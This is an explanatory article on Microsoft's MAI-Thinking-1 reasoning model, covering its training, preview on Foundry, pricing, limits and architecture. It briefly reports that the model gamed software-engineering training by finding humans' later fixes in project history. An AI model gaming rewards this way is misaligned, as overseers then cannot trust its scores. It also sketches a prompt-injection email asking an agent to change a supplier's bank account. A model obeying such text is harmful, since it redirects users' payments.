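# Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 reasoning model and its public preview on Microsoft Foundry

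## What Microsoft released, and what a reasoning model is

MAI-Thinking-1 is a large language model from Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that builds Microsoft's own AI models. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before answering. On 12 August 2026 Microsoft moved it from private preview to public preview on Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service where developers deploy and pay for models from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The move opened the model to any customer, where previously only those Microsoft had approved could use it. A public preview still comes before general availability, the point at which Microsoft treats a product as finished.

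Microsoft had announced the model ten weeks earlier, on 2 June 2026, in the opening keynote of Build, its annual developer conference. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, called it the company's "first reasoning model" on stage, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 21 months earlier, in September 2024, and Microsoft had sold OpenAI's reasoning models through Azure in the meantime. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, posted on the day of the keynote, Suleyman (2026) presented MAI-Thinking-1 as one of seven new in-house models. Microsoft AI also published a 109-page technical report on how it built and tested the model.

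In June a developer could only sign up and wait for approval. The June announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), promised a public preview "soon" on MAI Playground, the division's own site for trying out models; the August update gives Foundry as the place. The change made little noise. Microsoft (2026) left MAI-Thinking-1 out of its table of the models that Foundry gained in July and August, although the table has room for two MAI image models and a coding model. On 17 November the company released seven newer models, which it presented in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), and the menu on its site still offered MAI Thinking 1 as the model for "expert reasoning". (Microsoft AI dropped the hyphens from the name over the summer. The Foundry catalog keeps them.)

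In its August announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), Microsoft AI describes the model as state of the art in mathematics, knowledge and coding "for its weight class". It also says the model matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In the Foundry catalog entry, *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft claims the best ratio of price to performance in that class. Microsoft also says the training data are clean and traceable, and contain no output copied from other companies' models.

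Microsoft calls the model medium-sized. It has about one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, but uses only 35 billion of them on any one piece of text. Which rivals are in its "weight class" depends on which of those two figures is used. Gizmodo simply called it a 35-billion-parameter model. Microsoft AI was already advertising it as the most cost-efficient model in its tier in June, when, as *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted, the company had not disclosed the price.

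### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A common word such as "the" is usually one token, while a rare one such as "hyperparathyroidism" is split into several. MAI-Thinking-1 uses a fixed list of 200,019 possible tokens, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. It represents everything it handles, including code and equations, as a sequence of these tokens. Providers also bill by the token.

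The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. MAI-Thinking-1's window is 256,000 tokens, which Microsoft AI equates with a 600-page document. A developer who wants to compare two contracts of nearly that length has to leave something out or submit them in parts. The model's output also counts toward the window, so a document that fills it leaves no room for a reply.

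Microsoft AI built the model in stages. The early stages produced the base model, MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft AI trained to predict the next token on 30 trillion tokens of text in the main run and another 3.55 trillion in follow-up phases. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Microsoft AI says this training does not specify how the model should behave or how much computation it should use on a problem.

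Reinforcement learning supplies much of what is missing. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each one, and training adjusts the parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the correct answer to a mathematics problem is 240, and one of four attempts ends in 240 while the other three end in 704. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempt and lowers it for those in the other three. This kind of training doesn't require worked solutions, but it does require a known answer or some other reliable way of scoring, which is why it began with mathematics and code.

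Distillation is a quicker way to give a model the same skills. A developer has a strong model write out solutions to, say, a million problems, then trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Microsoft says it did not do this with anyone else's models, but it did distill from its own. It trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then trained a single model on their outputs.

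MAI-Base-1 has one trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them, about 3.5 percent, for any given token. These are called the active parameters. The model uses so few at a time because of a design called a mixture of experts. Every second layer contains 512 parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router picks 8 of them for each token. The other 504 do no work on that token. In a line of code, the token for a variable's name and the token for the bracket after it may pass through entirely different sets of eight. The router's selection patterns develop during training, and the experts need not specialize in subjects that a person would recognize.

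### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked for 17 times 24, it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. A model that answers at once has to commit to an answer from its first token, without working through these steps. The steps help because a model performs roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so more tokens before the answer mean more computation on the problem. Each new token can also draw on all the earlier ones, much as a person uses scratch paper.

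At the start of reinforcement learning for mathematics and science, Microsoft AI used a short written instruction to get this behavior: the assistant was to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The instruction produces the format and not the skill, as one of the report's examples makes plain. The problem comes from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It concerns the function

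f(x) = (x − 18)(x − 72)(x − 98)(x − k) / x

for positive x. For exactly three positive values of k, the function reaches its minimum at exactly two points, and the task is to add up those three values.

A weak version of the model tried pairs of the numbers 18, 72 and 98 from the problem as the two minimum points, which gave k = 40 and k = 152. It added these to 512 and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, then checked each one. For k = 512, the two points have to be the roots of x² − 350x − 8064, which are about 371.7 and −21.7. The problem allows only positive x, so the model rejected 512 and got the correct answer, 8 + 32 + 200 = 240. Both versions "reasoned" in the sense of writing out steps, but the stronger one derived its candidates and checked them. Microsoft AI picked these excerpts to illustrate a trend, so they don't show how often either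 result occurs.

Writing out this reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each requires about 70 billion arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of thumb of two operations for each of the 35 billion active parameters. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, it produces 5,200 tokens in total, 26 times as many as the answer alone. The user waits about 26 times as long for the complete answer, and if the provider charges for reasoning tokens as output, as is common, the charge for output grows by the same factor.

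So a reasoning model is worth using on some requests and wasteful on others, and a good one should reason little on easy questions. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as adapting its effort to the complexity of the prompt. A later product page, Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1*, also advertises user control over effort. It illustrates the range with mock-ups, not test timings, of a 42-page project brief that took 8 seconds of thought and a refund question that took 1.2 seconds in total.

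The technical report gives firmer evidence that length was a concern, because Microsoft AI built it into the scoring. For much of the training, each attempt lost points according to

penalty = 0.25 × (share of attempts that solve the problem) × (length of this attempt / maximum length)

Early on, the maximum length was 8,000 tokens. A 4,000-token attempt at an easy problem, one that the model solved 80 percent of the time, would lose 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. An attempt of the same length at a problem that it solved 10 percent of the time would lose only 0.0125 points. The formula therefore penalizes long attempts much more on easy problems than on difficult ones. Microsoft AI kept the maximum low at first because long attempts take a lot of compute to generate and rarely help while a model is still weak. It then repeatedly doubled the maximum until it reached 128,000 tokens, and dropped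 the penalty at the last step. Microsoft reports that, for the model on Foundry, it also shortened the chains of thought used in training, while preserving performance, so that a typical response would use fewer tokens.

### The hill-climbing machine

The technical report's title ends in "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine", and Microsoft presents this machine as a bigger achievement than the model. Hill climbing is an old computing term for a simple search method in which you change something, measure the result, keep the change if the score went up, and repeat. Microsoft AI applies the term to its whole process of making models. The machine includes the data pipelines, the training infrastructure, the tasks and rewards for reinforcement learning, the evaluations and the safety tests, and the idea is that each of these can go through the same loop. Suleyman uses the phrase more loosely, for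 an organization that keeps improving "cycle after cycle" as it adds computing power, better data and sharper tests.

In one turn of the loop, Microsoft AI tested whether the base model should have experts in every layer instead of every second layer, as in the existing design. It compared the existing design with two variants that had experts in every layer. For each design, it trained a series of small models of increasing size (a "scaling ladder") and worked out how much training the design needed to reach the same prediction error. The existing design needed 94 percent as many arithmetic operations as one variant and 103 percent as many as the other, but only 73 and 82 percent as many hours. Microsoft AI therefore kept experts in every second layer. If a variant had won, it would have become the baseline that the next proposal had to beat.

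Whenever a better base model is ready, the team trains it on successful attempts from the previous reinforcement learning run, then continues reinforcement learning from there. The team can therefore upgrade the base model without losing months of progress.

The obvious weakness of such a process is that it improves whatever the team measures. In training for software engineering, Microsoft AI found that the model sometimes searched a project's stored history for the fix that human programmers had later made, which can earn full marks without any of the intended work. The team deleted the later history from the training environments. That is a reasonable repair, but somebody first had to notice the problem, which was not visible from the score alone. The phrase "cycle after cycle" also refers to a series of models, and the reasoning series has only one so far.

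Microsoft AI sets out three principles for the work: capabilities should be learned and not inherited, simplicity is sustainable, and scientific rigor avoids shortcuts.

The principle about learning is an argument against distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate a teacher model. Microsoft AI concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that a distilled model stays tied to its teacher's design choices, is harder to steer, and cannot keep improving through a long run of reinforcement learning. MAI-Base-1 therefore began reinforcement learning without any prior exposure to chains of thought, and had to learn to produce them over thousands of training steps. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to tell customers exactly where its model came from. Good results from a model trained without distillation do not show that a distilled one would have done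 worse.

Simplicity mostly means reusing the same method. All three specialist models went through the same reinforcement learning procedure, with different tasks and rewards. Keeping things simple sometimes means accepting slightly lower performance. The team had seen some improvement from its own tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), but chose an existing one from OpenAI because it fitted the tools already in use.

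Rigor means testing design decisions in ways that could prove them wrong, as with the proposal to put experts in every layer. Suleyman says staff work the same way, in small teams that pursue falsifiable goals over short periods.

In its June and August announcements, Microsoft AI gives customers a different list of principles. It keeps the one about learning but replaces simplicity and rigor with clean data and self-sufficiency "across the entire stack", from chips to training software. The change makes commercial sense, because a corporate buyer's lawyers will ask where the data came from, and probably not whether the training recipe is simple. Self-sufficiency is still partly an aim. Microsoft AI wrote its own training software, but it trained the base model on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, and the report describes using Microsoft's own chip, the Maia 200, to run the finished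 model.

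## Access, limits and price on Microsoft Foundry

Any developer with an Azure subscription can now deploy MAI-Thinking-1 on Foundry, which means setting up an address for the model in their Azure account. Their software sends requests to that address, and Microsoft runs the model on its own machines and charges for the tokens. The developer never receives the model's weights (its trained parameters).

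Foundry offers more than 11,000 models, according to Microsoft's *Foundry Models* pricing page, but Microsoft sells only some of them itself. MAI-Thinking-1 is one of these "Direct from Azure" models, so customers pay for it through their ordinary Azure bill, with no other company involved.

### Where Microsoft processes the requests

Microsoft sells capacity on Foundry mainly through standard deployments, where the customer pays per token, and provisioned deployments, where the customer reserves capacity to get more predictable speed. According to Microsoft, both can offer up to three choices of location: global (any Azure region where the model runs), data zone (anywhere within the United States or within the European Union) and regional (one region that the customer picks).

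MAI-Thinking-1 comes in only one of these combinations, standard and global. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that serves life-science companies, reports this in *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* (2026), based on Microsoft's documentation as of September. Microsoft's pricing page also lists only a global version of MAI-Thinking-1, and the only MAI model with a price for reserved capacity there is the older MAI-DS-R1. The catalog entry for MAI-Thinking-1 mentions reserved capacity, but in a standard passage about Direct from Azure models in general, which doesn't show that Microsoft offers it for this model.

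For some customers, where Microsoft processes their prompts matters more than being unable to reserve capacity. Microsoft stores data in the geography the customer chose, such as Europe, but under a global deployment it may process prompts in any region where the model runs. A hospital in Munich whose rules require processing inside the European Union therefore can't use MAI-Thinking-1. It could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Microsoft also offers in an EU data zone. Data zones tend to cost slightly more. When Microsoft launched GPT-5.1 on Foundry, it charged $11 per million output tokens in a data zone and $10 globally. On its June product page, Microsoft AI promised availability "across multiple regions", but this is of little use to the hospital unless customers can choose the region.

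### Calling the model and running its tools

Applications access MAI-Thinking-1 through the Chat Completions API, an interface that OpenAI introduced and many other providers copied. Every request must include the whole conversation as a list of messages, each labeled as the developer's instructions, the user's words or an earlier reply. The API returns the next reply. Applications authenticate with an API key or through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organizations.

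Microsoft AI bases its claim of "seamless migration" on this interface. Software that already uses Chat Completions may need only a new address, key and model name in its code. Developers still have to retest their prompts, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. Software written for OpenAI's newer Responses API needs more work, and some OpenAI models on Foundry, including GPT-5.1-codex, accept only that API.

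The interface also supports function calling, which lets the model request that the application run a function. In the refund question from Microsoft AI's product page, for example, a customer opened a damaged order 34 days after it arrived. The model can't look up the shop's return policy, so the application sends the customer's message with a description of a function, such as `get_return_policy`, and the inputs it takes. The model replies with the function's name and input values. The application runs its own code to fetch the policy, then sends a second request that contains everything in the first and adds the policy as another message. The model then writes the answer.

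Microsoft AI says in the catalog entry that the model has "no native tool interface" and that the developer who connects it to tools is responsible for the security boundary around them. If the shop adds a second function, `issue_refund`, the developer should set the maximum refund in the function's code, where the model can't exceed it, and not only in the written instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

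Microsoft AI calls the model's reasoning trace "inspectable" on its product page. But according to the developer documentation that IntuitionLabs cites, the interface can return the reasoning only in encrypted form, which Microsoft describes as "opaque to your application". The documentation is the better guide for developers. When the model gives a wrong answer, they can see the answer and the function calls but not the steps that led to them. Other models on Foundry are more open. DeepSeek-R1, for example, returns its reasoning as readable text in a separate field, as Microsoft shows in a worked example.

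### Technical limits

MAI-Thinking-1 accepts and produces text only. A company has to convert scanned contracts to text first, and the model can use the data in a report's chart only if the application supplies the underlying numbers.

A reply can have at most 64,000 tokens. Input and output share the 256,000-token window, so a request that leaves room for the longest reply can hold 192,000 tokens of input, or about 450 pages by Microsoft AI's conversion. These limits are modest by current standards. GPT-5.4, which Microsoft has sold on Foundry since the spring, has a 1,050,000-token window, can write 128,000 tokens in one reply, and accepts images as well as text.

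The output limit matters more for a reasoning model than for an ordinary one, because the chain of thought normally counts toward it. On a very hard problem, the model could use all 64,000 tokens before reaching an answer. Microsoft AI let attempts run to 128,000 tokens at the end of training, so customers may not be able to match the published test scores on the hardest problems.

The training data end in July 2025, so the model has no information about later events, laws or software releases unless the application includes it in the prompt.

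In the catalog entry, Microsoft AI rules out using the model in any language outside a list in "§2.5", but the entry doesn't name those languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, from June, doesn't list supported languages either. A company that wants to serve customers in a language such as Polish should ask Microsoft first and then run its own tests.

The catalog lists the version as 2026-06-01, the day before the announcement and ten weeks before the public preview. The label therefore does not show whether Microsoft AI changed the model over the summer.

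### What preview status means

The catalog lists the model's lifecycle stage as "Preview". In its standard notice for public previews, which appears for example in *How to use reasoning models with Azure AI Foundry Models*, Microsoft warns that there is no service-level agreement, that it does not recommend the preview for production workloads, and that some features may be missing or restricted. IntuitionLabs reports that Microsoft attaches the first two warnings to MAI-Thinking-1.

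A service-level agreement is a promise about availability, usually with a partial refund if the seller breaks it. A promise of 99.9 percent availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. MAI-Thinking-1 has no service-level agreement, so customers have no claim under one if the model is unavailable for a day.

Microsoft says that Azure service-level agreements generally cover the models it sells directly, and that it supports those models. The preview notice withdraws the service-level agreement, so a customer shouldn't take support for granted either. Microsoft refers customers to the Supplemental Terms of Use for Microsoft Azure Previews for details. Before a company sends confidential material to the model, its lawyers should check those terms to see what support it will get and whether the usual data commitments apply.

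A preview can also change while a customer is using it. For OpenAI's preview models on Azure, Microsoft warns that it will upgrade every deployment to a later preview or to the finished version, and that these models don't follow the standard lifecycle. This warning covers only OpenAI's models, but it would be prudent to expect the same for MAI-Thinking-1. A developer can prepare by keeping a few hundred test prompts with known good answers and rerunning them whenever the version label changes.

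It is also unclear whether Microsoft would cover customers against copyright claims. Microsoft AI listed "copyright protection" among the model's features on the June product page. Businesses usually want an indemnity, under which the seller pays for the defense and any damages if a publisher sues the customer over text that the model wrote. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered one for OpenAI's models on Azure, called the Customer Copyright Commitment, to customers who keep the required safeguards in place. Microsoft AI does not specify on the product page or in the catalog entry whether that commitment extends to MAI-Thinking-1, or whether it applies during a preview. Training data that are clean, as claimed, may make a lawsuit less likely, but customers would still need a contract that obliges Microsoft to pay for one.

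The catalog nonetheless describes the model as "ready for enterprise deployments". Microsoft AI cites the context window, the provenance of the data, function calling and the ability to follow complex instructions in support. Those are properties of the model, while the preview notice concerns the service that delivers it, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a company that built the model into its daily operations, as "deployment" usually implies, would be doing what Microsoft recommends against. The model is suitable for a pilot project, or for an internal tool that staff could do without for a day. The later product page also displays the logos of Mayo Clinic, Pearson, McKinsey and Bristol Myers Squibb, but doesn't say what these organizations use the model for.

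On 13 November 2026, three months after the preview opened, Microsoft AI still described MAI-Thinking-1 as in public preview and gave no date for general availability or retirement. OpenAI's models have moved faster on Foundry. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all arrived there in September, and Microsoft listed all three as generally available by the middle of October.

### Uses that Microsoft rules out

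Microsoft AI has not designed or evaluated the model to make consequential decisions on its own. Its output should never be the only basis for a decision that affects someone's health, safety, legal position, finances, access to credit, job, schooling or housing. Customers in regulated fields still need a professional's advice.

The word "sole" matters because in the same entry Microsoft AI recommends the model for financial modeling, market sizing and forecasting, all of which feed into financial decisions. An analyst may use the model to draft a forecast, then check the assumptions and advise a client, but a lender may not let the model's output alone determine who gets a loan. Many real uses fall between these two. If a recruiter glances at the model's ranking of 300 applicants and interviews the top ten, a person has formally made the decision, but the ranking has in effect eliminated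 the other 290. The catalog gives no test for how much human review is enough.

Microsoft AI also has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted outside content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. Such agents are risky because a language model receives both instructions and data as text, and may treat data as instructions. For example, an agent might read emails from suppliers and update their payment details. An attacker could send it an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account and that the agent should change the record at once. If the software requires a person to approve every account change, that person can stop the attack even if the model follows the email's instruction.

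"Not evaluated" is a weaker claim than "unsafe", and it leaves customers to do the testing. Customers can also easily expose the model to untrusted content by accident. Microsoft AI promotes it for coding work that involves reading and editing files and running tests. A coding agent that downloads a software package from the internet and reads its documentation is already handling untrusted content.

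The remaining exclusions are more conventional: anything that Microsoft's acceptable use policy prohibits, and applications designed to deceive, surveil or manipulate people.

### The price

Microsoft's prices start at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. IntuitionLabs cites these prices from Microsoft's Foundry blog. The price-tracking site LLMReference gave the same prices on 17 October in *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), and also lists cached input at $0.20 per million tokens. Microsoft's pricing page has a separate price for cached input, but the $0.20 figure comes only from LLMReference and is unconfirmed. Microsoft describes its list prices as estimates because the actual price can depend on the customer's agreement, the date of purchase and the exchange rate.

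A mock-up on the product page shows a "cost per 1M tokens" of $0.002, a thousandth of the $2 input price. The most likely explanation is that someone mixed up the units, since $2 per million tokens equals $0.002 per thousand.

Cached input is text at the start of a request that the service recently processed for the same customer and can partly reuse. Conversations produce a lot of it because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one.

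Microsoft very probably bills the chain of thought as output, which would add a lot to the cost of a response, but it doesn't confirm this in the catalog entry or on the pricing page. Providers commonly do this, and Microsoft AI says in the catalog that shorter chains of thought reduce "the token cost of a typical response", which would matter little to customers if they didn't pay for those tokens. A developer can check by asking for a one-word answer to a hard question and looking at the number of output tokens on the bill.

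Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, roughly a 23-page document by Microsoft AI's conversion, and the model writes 2,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The cost is

input: 10,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.020

output: (2,500 + 500) × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.024

or $0.044 in total. The reasoning accounts for $0.020 of that, as much as the whole document. If Microsoft did not charge for reasoning, the total would be $0.024. At 100,000 such requests a month, the two readings give bills of $4,400 and $2,400.

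The table uses the same token counts for four other models on Foundry. Microsoft published the GPT-5.1 prices when the model launched in 2025. The GPT-5.4 prices come from IntuitionLabs, which took them from a price tracker. The prices for Anthropic's two Claude models come from a different tracker, CloudPrice's *Azure AI Foundry models*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
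|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1.25 | $10.00 | $0.0425 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $0.0440 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.0700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.1250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.2500 |

In this example, MAI-Thinking-1 costs about a third as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and about a sixth as much as Claude Fable 5. Its small number of active parameters helps make this price possible. GPT-5.1, an older model, costs slightly less, as it does whenever the output is less than 37.5 percent as long as the input. GPT-5.1 is therefore cheaper per token for long documents with short answers, but more expensive for short questions with a lot of reasoning.

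### Why the cheaper token may not give the cheaper result

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. But models split text differently, so the same document can be 10,000 tokens for one and 11,000 for another, and the amount of reasoning varies far more. If MAI-Thinking-1 needed 5,750 tokens of reasoning where GPT-5.4 needed 2,500, both would cost $0.07. MAI-Thinking-1 could write about 12,600 tokens of reasoning before it cost as much as Claude Opus 4.8.

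Failed attempts add to the cost too. If a model solves a task half the time and the customer can tell at once when it has failed, each success takes two attempts on average, or $0.088 at the rate in the example. That is still less than the cost of one attempt by Claude Opus 4.8. If a person who costs an employer $60 an hour has to check the result, each minute of checking costs $1, about 23 times as much as the request. A more expensive model that saved ten seconds of checking per task would then be the cheaper choice. In its chart of test scores against prices, CloudPrice marks Claude Fable 5 as one of the best-value models on Foundry, even though it is the most expensive in the table.

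The cost of running agents depends heavily on caching. A coding agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and make 20 requests, each adding 3,000 tokens to the history. The application resends the history every time, so the input totals 770,000 tokens, of which only 67,000 are new. At the full price, the input costs $1.54. If the service reuses everything it has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens for it, the input costs about $0.27. The price for cached input is the only one Microsoft hasn't visibly confirmed, and it could change the input bill for this kind of work by a factor of more than five.

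Microsoft AI's claim of the "best price-to-performance ratio" is about cost per finished task, which the catalog entry does not give. A customer can measure it by running the same 100 tasks from its own work through two or three models, then dividing each model's total cost, including the cost of staff time spent checking, by the number of usable results.

### Other ways to reach the model

People without an Azure subscription can try MAI Thinking 1 in a chat box on Microsoft AI's product page, as part of a "limited preview" called MAI Labs. MAI Labs is for personal, non-commercial use only, and users may not apply it or anything it generates to school or work, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the model would suit an employer. However, the first sample prompt on the same page asks for help with an infrastructure migration brief, which is usually a work task.

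In June Microsoft also planned to offer the model through three outside companies, as *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reported. Fireworks AI and Baseten run models for developers on rented hardware, and OpenRouter passes requests to many providers through a single interface.

The Baseten plan goes furthest because it would let customers change the model. According to Microsoft AI's entry on the Baseten site, Baseten will have access to the weights, and all its customers will be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. An insurer could use this to teach the model its claim categories and in-house abbreviations. Microsoft's pricing page lists fine-tuning prices for its small Phi models but none for MAI-Thinking-1, so Baseten would offer something Foundry customers can't currently buy. Customers still wouldn't hold the weights and would depend on Baseten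 to run the fine-tuned model. On 30 November 2026, almost six months after the announcement, the entry was still marked "Coming soon".

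## The architecture and what it saves when the model runs

Whoever runs MAI-Thinking-1, whether Microsoft on Foundry or eventually Baseten, has to keep the whole model in memory but uses only a small part of it for each token. Microsoft AI says the base model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. The reasoning model has the same design. In the Foundry catalog, Microsoft AI says the version on sale has the same architecture and size but reasons more efficiently and is better at using tools.

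### One token's path through 78 layers

MAI-Base-1 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It first looks up each input token in a table that holds 6,656 numbers for each of the 200,019 possible tokens. Those numbers then pass through 78 layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and adds the result of each to the numbers it received. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting numbers with the same table to get a probability for every possible next token.

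Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. To interpret "it" in a supply contract's "it shall deliver the goods", for example, the model must connect it with the company named earlier. To make such connections, each layer stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the stored keys to find the relevant earlier tokens, then mixes in their values.

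In 65 of the 78 layers, called local layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, a little over a page by Microsoft AI's conversion. The other 13, one in every six, are global and cover the whole text. Microsoft AI took this pattern from Google's Gemma 3. If a contract defines "Supplier" on page 2 and uses the word on page 300, only the global layers can connect the two places directly. Five local layers in a row can pass information along from about 2,500 tokens back, or roughly six pages.

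The feed-forward step processes each token separately. In the odd-numbered layers it is dense, meaning that every token uses all of its parameters. In the even-numbered layers it is a mixture of experts, which works as follows:

1. The router calculates a score for each of the 512 experts from the token's 6,656 numbers and picks the eight highest.
2. The layer compresses the 6,656 numbers to 3,072.
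3. It sends the compressed version to the eight experts, which may sit on eight different chips.
4. Each expert transforms the 3,072 numbers with its own parameters and returns 3,072 new ones.
5. The layer adds up the eight results, weighted by the router's scores, and expands the sum back to 6,656 numbers.

The compression is mainly meant to reduce traffic between chips. It comes from LatentMoE, an Nvidia design. In *LatentMoE* (2026), Elango, Bhatia and colleagues analyzed Qwen3-235B, an open model, on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They found that when the chips process many requests at once, exchanging data takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. With compression, the chips send fewer numbers per token, which reduces the traffic in proportion and also makes each expert smaller.

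Microsoft AI compresses by a cautious factor of about 2.2, compared with the typical factor of about 4 given in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Too much compression discards information that the experts need, and nobody has a formula for where that starts. The original study picked its factor by experiment, according to *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Microsoft AI chose 2.2 because the factor of 2 used in its smaller test models would have given 3,328 numbers here, and its communication software requires a multiple of 512. The router works from the uncompressed numbers, which preserves the quality of its choices, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

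### Where the parameters are, and how much arithmetic they cost

The layer dimensions in the technical report are enough to calculate how many parameters each part of the model has. These counts, in billions, add up to Microsoft AI's totals apart from rounding.

| Part of the model | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 942.2 | 14.7 |
| Attention | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Dense feed-forward steps | 5.2 | 5.2 |
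| Compression and expansion | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Token table | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 962 | 34.7 |

All of the saving comes from the experts, which account for 98 percent of the model's parameters but only 42 percent of those used for each token.

At two operations per active parameter, the arithmetic for one token comes to

MAI-Base-1: 2 × 34.7 billion = 69.4 billion operations per token

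dense model of the same total size: 2 × 962 billion = 1,924 billion operations per token

The dense model would need about 28 times as much arithmetic.

This rule leaves out the comparisons with earlier tokens, which grow with the length of the text. The 13 global layers need about 532,000 operations for every earlier token. At 5,000 tokens that adds less than 3 billion operations, which is small next to the 69 billion for the parameters. The two are equal at about 130,000 tokens, and at the full window of 262,144 the comparisons reach 140 billion. A token at the end of a 600-page document takes about three times as much arithmetic as one near the start. If all 78 layers were global, it would take about 13 times as much.

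### Memory for a long conversation

The stored keys and values also take up memory, and every conversation needs its own. MAI-Base-1 has 80 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, each in its own way. They share eight sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers per key and 128 per value. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes in each layer

The global layers keep this for all 262,144 tokens and the local layers only for the last 512, so a conversation that fills the window needs

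global layers: 13 × 262,144 × 4,096 bytes = 13.96 GB

local layers: 65 × 512 × 4,096 bytes = 0.14 GB

or about 14 GB in total. If all 78 layers were global, it would need about 84 GB. The 65 local layers together account for only 1 percent of the 14 GB, so almost all of what remains is the price of being able to look back at the entire text.

Sharing keys and values saves even more memory. If each of the 80 heads had its own set, storing them would take 141 GB instead of 14 GB. These figures assume that Microsoft stores each number in 2 bytes. At 1 byte, every figure here would halve.

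### Every expert still has to sit in memory

The router can send the next token to any of the 512 experts, so the chips have to keep all of them in memory. At 1 byte per parameter, the model takes up 962 GB. Microsoft's own chip for running models, the Maia 200, has 216 GB of memory, according to its January announcement, *Maia 200*. Just holding the parameters takes five of these chips, or nine at 2 bytes per parameter and three at half a byte. A dense model with 35 billion parameters would fit on one chip in all three cases.

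The attention savings then determine how many customers those chips can serve. Five chips have 1,080 GB, which leaves 118 GB after the parameters at 1 byte each. That is enough for eight conversations of maximum length at 14 GB, but only one at 84 GB. (A real system needs some of this space for other things.)

Chips also have to read parameters from memory before using them, and Elango and colleagues found that this usually takes longer than the arithmetic when a service has to respond quickly. With one conversation running, the chips read eight experts per layer for each new token. With 64 conversations, the router chooses eight experts for each conversation's token. If it spreads those choices evenly, the chips have to read about 63 percent of all experts to produce one new token per conversation. With 256 conversations, they have to read 98 percent, but that reading produces 256 tokens.

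Their formula also gives the point at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which is about 930 tokens at a time for an expert with MAI-Base-1's dimensions on a GB200 using 4-bit arithmetic. Each token is sent to only 1/64 of the experts, so about 59,000 tokens would have to go through the layer together to reach that point. Processing long prompts can supply that many. But a reasoning model also generates a lot of text, and that many tokens are harder to gather during generation because each conversation produces only one at a time.

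On its product page, Microsoft AI says that sparse routing "keeps serving cost near a mid-size dense model". This is true of arithmetic but not of memory. MAI-Thinking-1 does as much arithmetic as a dense model with 35 billion parameters, but needs 28 times as much memory to hold its parameters. Microsoft can spread the cost of that memory over many customers on shared chips, so its cost per token may well be close to a mid-size dense model's when traffic is heavy. A small operator serving a few users at a time would pay for a trillion-parameter model's memory and leave most of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle. In its August announcement, Microsoft AI more cautiously claims "a smaller inference footprint than much larger models".

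### Measured efficiency on Microsoft's chip

The technical report contains one measurement of the model in service. Microsoft AI ran MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200 chips and on Nvidia's GB200 with the same power budget per rack, and the Maia system generated over 40 percent more tokens per second.

Microsoft AI does not give the actual number of tokens per second, how long a user waited, or how many requests ran at once. These details matter because an operator can raise tokens per watt by processing more requests together, but each user then gets slower answers. The measurement also can't be converted into a cost per token, because electricity is only part of the cost and the chips are expensive. It compares two chips running the same model, so it doesn't measure how much the model's design saves.

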